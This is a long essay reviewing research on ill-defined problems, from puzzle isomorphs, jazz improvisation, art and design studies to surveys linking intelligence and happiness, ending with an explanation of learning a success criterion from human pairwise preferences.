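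The disk and monster versions of the puzzle have the same number of positions, so that number can't explain why the monster version is harder. Kotovsky and his colleagues noticed that people typically wander for a long time and then go almost straight to the solution once they can plan two moves together. People can see that a large disk won't fit on a small one, but with monsters they have to remember the rule and work out whether it applies, which leaves less working memory for planning.

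*Thinking With a Mouse* supports this explanation. People who could manipulate the monsters and globes on a screen solved the puzzle in half the time it took people using pencil and paper. Both groups had the same story and rules, so much of the difficulty came from what people had to keep in their heads.

These are large effects, but they concern human memory more than problem solving in general. For a computer that has the 27 positions stored, the problem is the same whether they stand for disks or monsters. But the experiments do show that a problem can meet Simon's conditions for being well structured and still take a person a lot of work to represent.

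In some experiments, the story used to present a problem changes how long people take to solve it but not what counts as a solution. In others, the wording changes what people prefer. Roitblat describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will probably kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had about a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. Asking a person for her success criterion may therefore produce a different criterion depending on how the question is worded.

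### Does skill at one kind of problem carry over?

Every puzzle so far has a fixed answer that the experimenter knows. Kochen (1974), in *Representations and Algorithms for Cognitive Learning*, argued that people aren't given well-defined problems in the world, such as using Euclid's algorithm to find whole numbers *x* and *y* for which 7*x* + 5*y* = 31. He wanted a program that would recognise and formulate problems for itself, but the learner he designed was still told whether each change in its situation was an improvement.

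If well-defined and ill-defined problems call on the same abilities, people who are good at one kind should tend to be good at the other. Gregory Schraw, Michael Dunkle and Lisa Bendixen tested this in *Cognitive Processes in Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problem Solving* (1995). They gave university students some problems with definite correct answers and an ill-defined problem without one. Students' performance on the well-defined problems did little or nothing to predict their performance on the ill-defined one. Their beliefs about knowledge, such as whether it is certain and unchanging, did help predict how well they did on the ill-defined problem.

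Critics can cite this low correlation as evidence that the two kinds of problem need different processes. But we would expect imprecise measurement to lower the correlation somewhat. A test's precision is measured by its reliability, which is 1 if the test has no random error. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the test with definite answers has a reliability of 0.8, and a single graded essay has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32. A correlation that small could easily fail to show up in a modest sample of students who are all fairly good at tests.

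A later study by Namsoo Shin, David Jonassen and Steven McGee, published in 2003, found more overlap between the two kinds of problem. Ninth-grade students worked on both kinds in an astronomy simulation. Their knowledge of astronomy and skill at justifying an answer predicted performance on both. Their attitudes to science and ability to monitor their own thinking also predicted performance on the ill-defined problems. This suggests that ill-defined problems require most of what well-defined problems require, as well as additional skills and attitudes.

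Neither study refutes Simon, who thought that ill-structured problems draw on a larger store of knowledge. Students who search in the same way can still know different things, so a student might do well at logic and badly on an essay about pollution because she has read little about pollution. To test whether the difference comes from knowledge or from how students search, an experimenter would first have to give everyone the same relevant knowledge. But having to decide which knowledge is relevant is much of what makes the problem ill-defined.

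### Restating the problem first

A more direct test is to have people work on a problem's definition and see whether their solutions improve. Suppose a café is losing money. One person might restate the problem as "How can we attract more people at lunchtime?" and another as "How can we get by with fewer customers?" The second person would naturally consider shorter opening hours, which might never occur to the first.

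In *Putting Creativity to Work* (1993), Matthew Redmond, Michael Mumford and Richard Teach ran an experiment in which undergraduates solved a marketing problem under the direction of a leader. The researchers varied whether the leader had the students think about how to define the problem before trying to solve it, whether the leader set learning goals, and whether the leader built up their confidence. Thinking about the definition first led to solutions that judges rated higher in quality and originality.

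Greater confidence had this benefit too, so it wasn't unique to redefining the problem. Restating a problem also makes people spend longer on it before they commit to an answer. To show that restating itself helps, an experiment would need a comparison group that spends the same time and effort on the problem in some other way.

In work published in 1997 and 1998, Roni Reiter-Palmon, Mumford and their colleagues also studied differences between people. They asked people to restate everyday problems in several ways, and used the restatements to measure how good each person was at constructing problems. People who were better at it tended to produce solutions that judges rated as more original and of higher quality. But inventive people may write both inventive restatements and inventive solutions, even if restating a problem doesn't help them solve it. The experiments that assign some people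 to restate the problem avoid this difficulty, so they are more informative about step 3 of the critics' argument.

Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues combined the results of many studies in *Problem Finding and Creativity: A Meta-Analytic Review* (2020). They found that problem finding, which includes noticing a problem, formulating it and posing new ones, had a positive correlation of about 0.2 with creativity.

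That is a modest relationship. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so differences in problem finding account for about 4% of the differences in creativity. If scores on both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for problem finding has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for creativity, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Random error in the measurements would make the relationship look weaker than it is, while overlap between them would make it look stronger. For example, a person who is quick with words will do well both on a test that asks for as many problems as they can think of and on one that asks for as many uses for a brick. The average also covers tasks that have little in common, from written exercises to arranging objects for a drawing, as in Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's research on art students.

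A correlation of 0.2 measures how closely skill at problem finding is related to creativity. It doesn't show that defining a problem is only 4% of the work of solving it. If everyone in a study had to spend half their time on the definition and did it about equally well, the correlation would be close to zero. Step 3 is about how much work the definition takes, and measuring that requires records of what people spend their time on.

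In the experiments on creative solutions, the participants also don't have to settle what a good solution is, because the researchers have already chosen quality and originality as the standards for judges to apply. The judges can rate a clever advertisement without being able to say what makes it clever, so their criterion is at least partly recognisable. But it isn't open like a gardener's, because nothing the participant does is supposed to change it. A student who concluded that the company should drop the product might have defined the marketing problem better than anyone else, but judges expecting a marketing plan could still give her a low score.

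## Composers, artists and designers observed at work

Composers, artists and designers usually have to decide for themselves much of what counts as a good solution, so several researchers have watched them at work. Some of these studies record how people divide their effort between defining a problem and solving it.

### A fugue composed aloud

Around 1960, Walter Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez, who both taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, recorded a composer saying what he was thinking as he wrote a fugue at the piano. A fugue is a piece in which several melodic lines take up the same theme in turn and overlap. The work took at least five sessions. *On fugues and functionalism* (Bell, 2020) describes the 150-page transcript, which mixes the composer's words with the music he tried out. Reitman analysed the transcript in his 1965 book *Cognition and Thought*.

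Simon quotes Reitman on how the initial requirement, to write a fugue, expands into smaller tasks, and an episode near the beginning of the transcript shows where the expansion leads:

1. A fugue needs an exposition, a development and a conclusion.
2. The exposition needs a theme and something to set against it.
3. The composer settles on a theme.
4. He now needs a counter-melody that fits this theme but has an identity of its own.
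5. He tries an idea that he calls "enlarged syncopation" (syncopation puts accents off the beat) and drops it at once, because it repeats the theme.

Reitman called this "constraint proliferation". Other constraints came from the instrument. The composer kept saying he wanted to write "pianistically", meaning in a way that suits the piano, though nobody had asked him to.

Simon's account of the architect's memory covers much of this. The composer could have retrieved the rule that a counter-melody should differ from the theme, which is in any textbook on fugues. But he couldn't apply it until he had chosen a theme, and with a different theme he might have kept the syncopated idea. A program could follow the same five steps if it had some reason to prefer one theme to another, but the steps don't supply that reason.

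Reitman had hoped to explain the composer's behaviour with the General Problem Solver, but found that early versions of the program could not account for important parts of that behaviour. He designed a new program, Argus, which could work on parts of a problem out of order. Bell (2021), in *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard*, reports that Reitman wanted Argus to be interruptible by ideas about other matters, as the composer was. Reitman admitted that a program that could compose a fugue was still some years off.

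The study covers one composer writing one fugue, and he complained that it was hard to work with someone in the room and to have to speak. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of many experiments in 2011 and found that thinking aloud makes almost no difference to how well people perform, though it can slow them down. But most of those tasks were very unlike composing a fugue. The tape also did not record whatever the composer did without words or notes. Bell points out the irony that Sánchez taught eurythmics, a way of learning music through bodily movement.

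### Why improvising differs from composing

An improviser has to come up with the next phrase while playing. In *Thinking in Jazz*, cerra reposts a passage where the ethnomusicologist Paul Berliner explains that jazz players usually start from a tune with a melody, called the head, and a chord sequence, called the changes. They then invent new melodies over the changes.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argues in *How Jazz Musicians Improvise* (2002) that inventing the melodies and inventing the chord sequence need algorithms of different power. He thinks that only three kinds of algorithm can be creative:

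- One kind produces ideas more or less at random and then uses the constraints to select among them, as evolution does.
- Another uses all the constraints while producing an idea. Everything it produces is acceptable, and it picks arbitrarily among whatever possibilities remain.
- The last uses some constraints to produce ideas and others to revise them.

Johnson-Laird assigns improvised melodies to the second kind and chord sequences to the last. Suppose a soloist reaches a G7 chord, which contains the notes G, B, D and F. She has just played D and wants the line to rise gently, so she can go straight to F or pass through E. To decide, she needs to know the current chord, the last note and the direction of the line, but she doesn't need a record of rejected ideas. In his account, constraints like these determine the pitches, and typical jazz rhythms determine when to play them.

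A composer writing a chord sequence can work backwards from the last chord. If she wants a strong return to C, she can put G7 before it, then D minor before the G7 and A7 before the D minor. The audience hears A7, D minor, G7, C. She also has to make the sequence fill the right number of bars, and may have to remove some of the chords. She therefore needs paper or a good memory for unfinished versions.

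Two other studies of players fit the claim that improvising places little load on working memory. In *Cognitive dimensions of instrumental jazz improvisation*, experienced players produced well-formed solos while doing a second task. Beaty, Frieler and colleagues found in *Expert Musical Improvisations Contain Sequencing Biases Seen in Language Production* that eminent soloists tend to begin a phrase with material that comes easily, as speakers do with sentences. This would give the soloists time to plan the rest of the phrase while playing.

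Johnson-Laird's claim that improvisers don't draw on a memorised library of phrases is more doubtful. Norgaard (2014), in *How Jazz Musicians Improvise*, tested it on 48 solos by the saxophonist Charlie Parker. He counted how often each sequence of four intervals (the steps between five notes) recurred across the solos. He did the same for Parker's intervals in random order, and for solos that a rule-based program without stored phrases generated for the same chords.

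| | Parker | Parker's intervals shuffled | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that start a pattern found at least twice | 82.6% | 60.1% | 52.2% |
| Notes that start a pattern found at least 10 times | 48.5% | 6.1% | 7.2% |

The first row is less impressive because even shuffled intervals often repeat by chance, but the second row is hard to explain by chance. Parker also played one string of 50 notes twice, while the program never repeated a string longer than 11 notes. Norgaard concludes that stored phrases are essential to improvising, although he acknowledges that a program with better rules might repeat itself more.

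Bass players may rely less on patterns learned beforehand. Nurmi (2023), in *Temporal constraints and creativity in bass lines of eminent jazz musicians*, analysed 42 bass lines by Paul Chambers and Ron Carter. Of the patterns that recurred, fewer than a fifth did so at least twice in two or more lines, so he suggests that learned patterns may play a surprisingly small part. But those few patterns were very common, making up 41% to 83% of all the patterns in Chambers's lines, depending on length.

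Both theories explain how a soloist can manage without testing each phrase on stage. In both, most of the work of finding out what sounds good happened earlier, since rules would exclude wrong notes before she plays them and she could have judged stored phrases at home.

### Learning what sounds right

Berliner interviewed more than fifty professional musicians for *Thinking in Jazz* (1994). They described learning by copying solos from records, playing along with them, and sitting in with better players, who let them know when something was wrong. Beginners who learn this way aren't given a definition of good jazz. The pianist Walter Bishop Jr. told Berliner that a player moves from imitation to assimilation and then to innovation.

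*Ways of the Hand* (1978) is the sociologist David Sudnow's account of learning jazz piano. A teacher gave him chords and the scales that go with them, and he practised until he could play suitable notes at speed, but it still didn't sound like jazz to him. He made progress after watching the pianist Jimmy Rowles in a club and copying the way Rowles sat and moved. The rules gave Sudnow a problem space with legal moves, but he judged the result by a criterion they didn't contain. He could hear that he was failing long before he could do anything about it. The account is one man's recollection, though few people have described the process so closely.

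Andrew Goldman deliberately produced the same gap in an experiment that Norgaard summarises. He asked advanced jazz pianists to improvise on a common chord sequence in B flat, a familiar key, and in B, an unfamiliar one. In B their playing was more predictable and kept more closely to the notes of the key. They said they could imagine phrases that would suit the music but couldn't get their hands to play them.

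In *Descriptions of Improvisational Thinking by Artist-level Jazz Musicians* (Norgaard, 2008), seven leading players recorded a blues solo over a drum track and then described their thinking. Norgaard reported in a 2011 paper that the strategies players mentioned most were combining ideas they already knew, which one player compared to fitting Lego bricks together, and choosing notes to suit the harmony. These strategies match the two theories surprisingly well. But players who have studied with teachers may describe what they were taught to do, and neither strategy explains why a player kept one idea in her repertoire and forgot another.

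### Do expert listeners agree?

A player who can hear when her own solo works has a recognisable criterion. For jazz as a whole to have one, different listeners would have to hear roughly the same thing. The psychologist Teresa Amabile published a way to check this in 1982, the Consensual Assessment Technique:

1. Recruit people who know the field well.
2. Have each of them rate the works alone, without any training or definition of creativity.
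3. Tell them to compare the works with each other, not with an ideal, and give each judge a different random order.
4. Calculate how well the judges agree. If they agree well enough, treat their average as the score.

The method uses a criterion that nobody has stated, and part of the question becomes who should judge. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, ask what makes somebody an expert in a field and how much expertise a judge of creativity needs.

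In *A matter of taste* (2003), Eisenberg and Thompson had 10 expert judges rate 16 keyboard improvisations. Ratings of complexity, creativity and technical quality accounted for 76% of the variation in how much the judges liked the pieces, so their preferences were far from arbitrary. But this figure doesn't measure how much the judges agreed with each other, because two judges could each like the pieces they found creative and still disagree about which pieces those were.

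In 2001, Maud Hickey directly measured how closely judges agreed when rating compositions by children aged about ten. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, music theorists scored 0.73 and music teachers 0.64. Professional composers scored 0.04, about what random ratings would produce, so they showed no common standard for judging the pieces. However, the study included only a few composers, and they don't usually judge children's work.

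In *Listeners' and Performers' Shared Understanding of Jazz Improvisations*, Schober and Spiro (2016) examined whether people agree about what happened in the music. A saxophonist and a pianist played three improvisations together, and both musicians and an expert listener commented on them. The researchers turned the comments into 24 statements, and 239 musically experienced listeners rated their agreement with each. These listeners' ratings resembled the expert listener's far more often than either performer's. Even people with similar musical backgrounds sometimes heard the same improvisation in radically different ways.

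Agreement figures for a panel are easy to misread because they rise with the number of judges. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at 0.4, the average rating of ten judges has a reliability of (10 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87, which looks excellent. But if two of those judges hear the same two tunes, they will prefer the same one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

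Ratings like these are good enough for comparing two groups of students, but they are much less useful as the test in a search, because a search looks for extremes. If a program wrote a million tunes and you kept the one that a single judge liked best, a second judge would, on average, place it no higher than the top 1 in 40. If you used the average rating of all ten judges instead, a new listener would place the winner at about the top 1 in 500, but each of the ten would have to listen to a million tunes.

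The figures don't show why judges disagree. Each judge may have a steady taste, in which case the criterion is disputed but every listener still has a usable test. Or judges may rate the same solo differently from day to day, which would make even one person's taste a poor test. Researchers could find out by having the same people rate the same solos again a month later. Agreement also depends on which solos the judges hear. Almost anyone can tell Charlie Parker from a beginner, so a panel that hears both will seem more unanimous than one that hears ten professionals.

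One response is to try to write the criterion down. Jordanous and Keller statistically analysed the language people use to discuss improvisation, and used the results to draw up benchmarks for how creative an improviser is. The benchmarks help a teacher say what a student should work on, but a judge still has to listen to decide whether the student has done it.

Rohrmeier (2022), in *On Creativity, Music's AI Completeness, and Four Challenges for Artificial Musical Creativity*, explains why rules alone can't determine whether music is good. Some parts of music, such as counterpoint, resemble chess in having formal rules and an enormous space of possibilities, but music has no simple reward like winning. A piece's worth depends on whether it convinces a listener, which it may do by breaking the rules. So the evidence supports a recognisable criterion for parts of jazz, such as playing notes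 that fit the chords, and a partly disputed one for whether a solo is good.

### Art students and a table of objects

In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how art students find something to draw. They showed 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago a table with 27 objects. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on a second table and drew the result. The only goal in the instructions was that the drawing should please the student.

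The researchers scored each student's problem finding by how many objects he handled before drawing, how closely he examined them, and how unusual his choices were compared with other students'. While he drew, they also noted how long the final composition took to appear and whether he changed the arrangement or started again. One student might pick up three familiar objects and sketch the final layout within minutes, while another might still be rearranging his objects when the first had nearly finished.

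A panel of artists and critics then rated the drawings. *The Creative Vision* (1976) reports that students' scores for problem finding before drawing correlated at about 0.5 with originality and about 0.4 with overall artistic value. The correlation with craftsmanship was weaker, and chance could explain it. These results are consistent with handling the objects having affected what a student drew more than how skilfully he drew it.

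About seven years later, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi found out what had become of the students. Many had given up art, and a few were exhibiting successfully. Problem finding during the hour or so with the objects correlated at about 0.3 with success as an artist. With 31 people, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. For the correlation between problem finding and originality, the range is roughly 0.2 to 0.75.

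The study doesn't show that exploring made the drawings better. A student with many ideas may handle more objects because he can see uses for them. Success as an artist also isn't the same as making good art. The researchers judged success by measures such as exhibitions and reputation among critics, so it depends partly on galleries, and perhaps on whether a student's family could support him until a gallery took an interest. The artists on the rating panel belonged to the same art world. If the galleries and the panel favoured the same style, the ratings and the careers aren't independent evidence of quality.

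### Newspapers on a train

Designers have clients, so their work has firmer requirements than a still life. For *Creativity in the design process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for Dutch trains and had them think aloud as they worked. The designers could ask the experimenter for information, which he had ready on cards.

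According to the information, much of the litter on trains is newspapers. Designers who noticed this began to think about keeping newspapers separate from other litter. A newspaper rack is a possible solution, but it also changes the problem. The bin can be smaller because it no longer has to hold newspapers, and the next passenger might like to read a paper left in the rack. The question of where passengers should put their litter becomes a question of which things are litter. Dorst and Cross describe design as the "co-evolution" of problem and solution, borrowing a model from Mary Lou Maher and her colleagues. The designer works out part of the problem, uses it to get an idea, and then uses the idea to revise the problem, until the two fit together.

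Simon's architect goes through a similar cycle, and one detail of the experiment favours Simon's explanation. All nine designers thought of separating the newspapers, and they tended to treat the idea as their own discovery. If nine people given the same facts reformulate a problem in the same way, the reformulation probably follows from those facts and ordinary professional knowledge, so a program with both might find it too. But the experimenters had written the cards, and somebody had already decided that the proportion of newspapers was worth including, whereas a designer on a real project might have to spend a week on trains to notice it.

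*Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) describes design as a task that involves finding, refining and reformulating goals and constraints. In a related study that year, Pirolli and Vinod Goel compared an architect, a mechanical engineer and an instructional designer with people solving puzzles in which letters stand for digits. They classified what everyone said while thinking aloud. Roughly a quarter of the designers' statements were about structuring the problem, compared with almost none of the puzzle solvers'.

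A quarter is a substantial share, as step 3 of the critics' argument requires, but it is too small to support the claim that formulating the problem is the real work and the rest is routine. The figure comes from only three designers, and counting statements is a crude measure of effort, since one remark about what the client needs can save a day of drawing. The researchers had also written the design briefs beforehand, so the count leaves out any work that went into deciding that something needed designing.

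## Surveys of intelligence and happiness

Living well is an even less defined problem than those the artists and designers faced, since they at least had a task to start from, even if it was only to make a drawing they liked. Experimental History's *Why aren't smart people happier?*, an essay by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, uses happiness surveys to test whether intelligence helps with this problem. If intelligence is a general ability to solve problems, more intelligent people should be happier. Mastroianni argues that they aren't, and attributes this to the kind of problem that intelligence tests contain.

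### What test questions have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he put this down to a general mental ability. Researchers have confirmed the pattern many times since. Mastroianni accepts it but thinks the tests are less varied than they look. Whether the questions are about words, numbers or shapes, they share four features:

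1. The relationships between the variables are stable.
2. Nobody disputes that the question is a problem, or whether someone has solved it.
3. There is a limited amount of relevant information and a limited number of possible actions.
4. The problem is repeatable, so the same method works when the details change.

Unlike finding the area of a trapezoid, which has all four features, living a life you like has none. There are endless possible moves and no agreed way to tell whether you have succeeded. What makes one person happy may make another miserable, and what worked at 21 may not work at 31. Mastroianni concludes that the two kinds of problem need "completely different problem-solving skills", so test scores should barely predict happiness.

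He also accepts the strong conclusion about machines, calling AI "hopeless" at poorly defined problems. But he points out that most well-defined problems were once poorly defined. Landing on the moon wasn't a sensible goal for anyone who thought the moon was a god. This example counts against his claim that the skills are completely different, because the astronomers who worked out what the moon is relied heavily on geometry and measurement.

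### How large is the correlation?

The General Social Survey, conducted in the United States since 1972, includes a short vocabulary test and a question about whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Mastroianni found a correlation of −0.06 between vocabulary and happiness among 30,346 people. In a sample that large, the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to notice among one's friends.

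The minus sign may be a mistake. The survey's data files code "very happy" as 1 and "not too happy" as 3, so an analyst who doesn't reverse the scale will get a negative correlation if people with larger vocabularies are happier. Mastroianni doesn't mention reversing it. Reason (2016) quotes a study that estimated that over 40% of the most verbally intelligent people would call themselves very happy, compared with 24% of the least. That study compared people with others of similar age, gender and location and held their social and economic background constant, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Mastroianni's.

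Mastroianni also cites two reviews and a large British survey. The more negative review appears to be Veenhoven and Choi's *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?* (2012), which covered 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and found no correlation overall. The studies were too different to combine numerically, so Veenhoven and Choi summarised the results in words. Some of the studies also have little bearing on most people. One found that people with IQs above 180 were no happier than people with IQs above 140.

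*Are smarter people happier?*, by Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues, combines the results of a larger set of studies. The 33 papers on life satisfaction covered nearly 50,000 people, according to Jarrett (2017) in *Smarter people are happier, says new analysis involving 80,000 participants*. The correlation between intelligence and life satisfaction was positive but so weak that chance could explain it. More intelligent people tended to have better-paid and more complex jobs, which in turn were associated with greater satisfaction.

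The British survey is probably the one analysed in *The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (Ali, Ambler and colleagues, 2012). It covered 6,870 adults in England, who read a list of 50 words aloud as a test of verbal IQ and answered a question about happiness much like the American one. The very happy had an average IQ of 103.3, the fairly happy 102.1 and the not too happy 100.2. These averages imply a correlation of about 0.05.

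*An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* (Armitage, Wootton and colleagues, 2024) followed British children who had taken an intelligence test at age eight. As young adults, those with higher scores were slightly less happy but slightly more satisfied with their lives. The highest correlation comes from *Who Does Well in Life?*, a study of older Americans.

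| Source | People | What they reported | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastroianni | 30,346 Americans | Happiness | −0.06 (sign uncertain) |
| Ali and colleagues | 6,870 adults in England | Happiness | about 0.05 |
| Armitage and colleagues | 3,179 young British adults | Happiness | about −0.04 |
| Armitage and colleagues | The same young adults | Life satisfaction | about 0.07 |
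| *Who Does Well in Life?* | Older Americans | Life satisfaction | 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.05 gives someone in the top half for intelligence about a 52% chance of being in the top half for happiness. With a correlation of 0.16, the chance is 55%. So Mastroianni is right that intelligence tests barely predict happiness, though most of these results are slightly positive.

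He makes a similar argument about history. Over the last generation or so, people landed on the moon, wiped out smallpox and gained about 15 IQ points, but Americans didn't become happier. But when Veenhoven and Choi compared 143 countries, average IQ and average happiness correlated at 0.60, and still at 0.35 after they allowed for income. Many researchers reject the national IQ figures they used, however, because the samples for some poor countries were small or unrepresentative. There was also almost no correlation within Africa or within eastern Europe, so much of the overall correlation may reflect other differences between regions.

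### What remains after income and health

Ali and colleagues compared people with IQs of 70 to 79 with people with IQs of 120 to 129. They divided the odds of a less happy answer in the low-IQ group by the odds in the high-IQ group. A ratio above 1 means the low-IQ group was less happy.

| Held constant | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.43 |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 1.53 |
| These and income | 1.24 |
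| These and self-reported health | 1.23 |
| These and symptoms of anxiety and depression | 1.21 |
| These and needing help with daily activities | 1.14 |
| All of the above, with marital status and social life | 0.73 |

Once the researchers adjusted for income or health, chance could explain the remaining difference. When they adjusted for all the factors at once, the low-IQ group was happier than the high-IQ group, but by only slightly more than chance would explain.

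The last row doesn't show that intelligence makes people unhappy. If intelligence helps a woman earn more and stay healthy, and this makes her happier, then comparing her only with people of equal income and health leaves out that benefit. Holding anxiety and depression constant is even stranger, because it nearly holds happiness constant. Only 9% of people with many symptoms of anxiety and depression called themselves very happy, compared with 46% of the rest. The first two rows are the relevant ones for Mastroianni's question of whether intelligent people end up happier.

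Armitage and colleagues used genetic variants associated with intelligence to try to separate cause from correlation. Parents pass these variants on roughly at random, so comparing people who have different variants is somewhat like running an experiment. Variants that raise intelligence had no detectable overall effect on well-being. When the researchers held years of schooling constant, intelligence had a slightly negative effect and schooling had a positive one. Intelligence may therefore slightly reduce well-being while the benefits of schooling offset the reduction, although the method assumes that the variants don't affect well-being in other ways.

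### Wise reasoning

If intelligence tests measure the wrong skill, a test of the right one should predict happiness better. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues tried such a test in *A route to well-being* (2013). They had a random sample of Americans read about conflicts, such as a dispute between groups or a letter to an advice columnist, and predict what would happen next. Raters scored the answers for wise reasoning, which included seeing other people's points of view, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for a compromise.

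People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. These links held after the researchers controlled for social and economic background, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being.

Mastroianni's argument predicts this result, but the difference between wisdom and intelligence may be smaller than it sounds. Wise reasoning correlated with life satisfaction at only about 0.17, nearly the same as the correlation for intelligence in *Who Does Well in Life?*. The wise-reasoning estimate came from roughly 150 people, so the true correlation could be close to zero or as high as 0.3. Wiser people also didn't report more positive feelings from day to day.

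No independent team appears to have repeated the study with the same measure. The closest study is Santos and Grossmann's larger *Cross-Temporal Exploration of the Relationship Between Wisdom-Related Cognitive Broadening and Subjective Well-Being* (2020), which used surveys of 4,963 Americans over about 20 years. They analysed half the data, published their predictions and then tested them on the other half. People who scored higher on open-mindedness were slightly more satisfied ten years later, with an effect of 0.08 after adjusting for their initial satisfaction.

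But people rated their own open-mindedness, using three statements. One was that life had been "a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth", which contented people may be more likely to agree with. Veenhoven and Choi refused to use self-ratings for this reason. They noted that happiness correlates strongly with how intelligent people think they are, but hardly at all with their test scores.

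Other measures of wisdom give less encouraging results. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes interviews in which people discussed their strengths and weaknesses as friends. Raters scored their insight, and the scores did not correlate with well-being. Santos and Grossmann also mention a study in which people with a broader outlook reported fewer negative feelings but also fewer positive ones. So some evidence suggests that skill at handling conflicts is associated with a better life, but it does not show that researchers have found the ability that intelligence tests miss.

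### Other explanations for the weak correlation

A reader who commented on Mastroianni's essay argued that genes and personality account for most differences in happiness. In *Who Does Well in Life?*, all five of the main personality traits predicted life satisfaction better than cognitive ability did. If temperament and luck matter this much, no problem-solving skill can correlate strongly with happiness. Suppose they explain 90% of the variance in happiness, and skill at living explains the other 10%. Even a perfect test of that skill would correlate with happiness at only √0.1, or about 0.32. If intelligence correlated with the skill at 0.3, its correlation with happiness would be 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.1. Intelligence and skill at living could therefore overlap a fair amount even if the correlation between intelligence and happiness is near zero.

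People may also get used to whatever they achieve. An intelligent person might choose a good career and a good place to live, enjoy both for a year, and then feel much as before. She would have solved her problems without raising her score on a happiness survey. The same process could explain why decades of progress didn't make Americans happier. Veenhoven and Choi consider the related idea that intelligent people expect more, but doubt it because they think people judge their happiness mainly by how they feel rather than by comparing their lives with an ideal.

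The same reader suggested that many people care more about status, money or living up to their idea of themselves than about happiness. In *Who Does Well in Life?*, cognitive ability correlated with income (0.34) and wealth (0.40), so intelligent people seem to be better at getting some of the things people want. This is awkward for Mastroianni, who gives choosing a career as an example of a poorly defined problem but accepts that test scores help predict what kind of job a person gets. Brown and colleagues (2021) likewise found that higher ability was generally an advantage in life, with no point beyond which it stopped helping.

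Crude measures only partly explain why the correlation between intelligence and happiness is so weak. A vocabulary test captures only part of intelligence, and a happiness question with three possible answers can't distinguish between most people. But if the test had a reliability of 0.7 and the question 0.5, correcting for measurement error in both would raise a correlation of 0.05 only to about 0.08. A broader test might find a stronger correlation by measuring abilities that vocabulary leaves out.

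### Which happiness?

All these studies assume that a person's answer to a survey question shows how well her life is going. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and their theories of well-being fall into three main groups. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

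A novelist might be anxious most days, have written the books she always wanted to write, and have lost touch with all her friends. Her life goes badly on the first theory and well on the second, and on the third it depends on what is on the list. More facts about her wouldn't settle how well her life is going, so the criterion for happiness is disputed as well as personal. Mastroianni similarly says that some people will insist he isn't really happy until he finds religion or falls in love.

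Before researchers can measure happiness, they have to decide what counts as happiness or let respondents decide. Veenhoven and Choi define it as the enjoyment of one's life as a whole, which rules out most objective-list theories. Ali and colleagues let people apply their own standards, so two people who both answer "very happy" may mean different things. The choice can even affect the direction of the result, as it did for the young British adults who were less happy but more satisfied.

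Mastroianni argues that intelligence doesn't help with happiness because happiness is poorly defined, but his evidence is a correlation with a definite score. Plenty of well-defined achievements also have little to do with intelligence. A 100-metre sprint has clear rules and a measured time, but nobody would expect a vocabulary test to predict the winner. A weak correlation shows that whatever the test measures contributes little to the outcome, which can happen for many reasons besides a missing definition.

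Mastroianni could reply that the survey supplies only the second of his four features, an agreed way to tell whether someone has succeeded. It doesn't make the causes of happiness stable, limit the possible actions or make the problem repeatable. That reply is fair, but it attributes the difficulty to the problem space instead of the success criterion, and the correlations can't show which is responsible.

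An experiment might test whether intelligence fails to make people happier because happiness lacks a clear criterion. Researchers could ask half of a large group to raise their score on a particular life-satisfaction question over a year, and the other half to become happier in whatever sense they liked. If the missing criterion is the obstacle, intelligence test scores should predict improvement better in the first group. The researchers would need a measure of satisfaction that is hard to fake, because participants could raise their questionnaire scores just by ticking higher numbers.

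## Machines that learn the success criterion from human judgements

Engineers have a practical reply to Mastroianni's claim that AI is hopeless at poorly defined problems. If a system can learn the success criterion from people's choices, nobody has to state it. A cook who can't write down what makes a good soup can still say which of two soups is better, and a program can search for a scoring rule that predicts her choices. A second program can then search for recipes that score highly. Companies train AI assistants partly this way.

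### From choices to a score

The method has three steps:

1. Show people pairs of attempts at a task and ask which attempt in each pair is better.
2. Fit a score to their choices. A neural network takes an attempt and returns a number, and training adjusts the network until the numbers predict the choices as well as possible.
3. Train another system to produce attempts with high scores.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

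chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose a listener hears tunes A and B several times and picks A three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so in the best-fitting scores, A leads B by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. She also picks B over C three times out of four, so B leads C by 1.1. A therefore leads C by 2.2, and the formula gives a 90% chance that she would pick A over C, even though she has never compared them. In practice the network computes each score from the notes or the sound, so it can also score a tune that nobody has heard.

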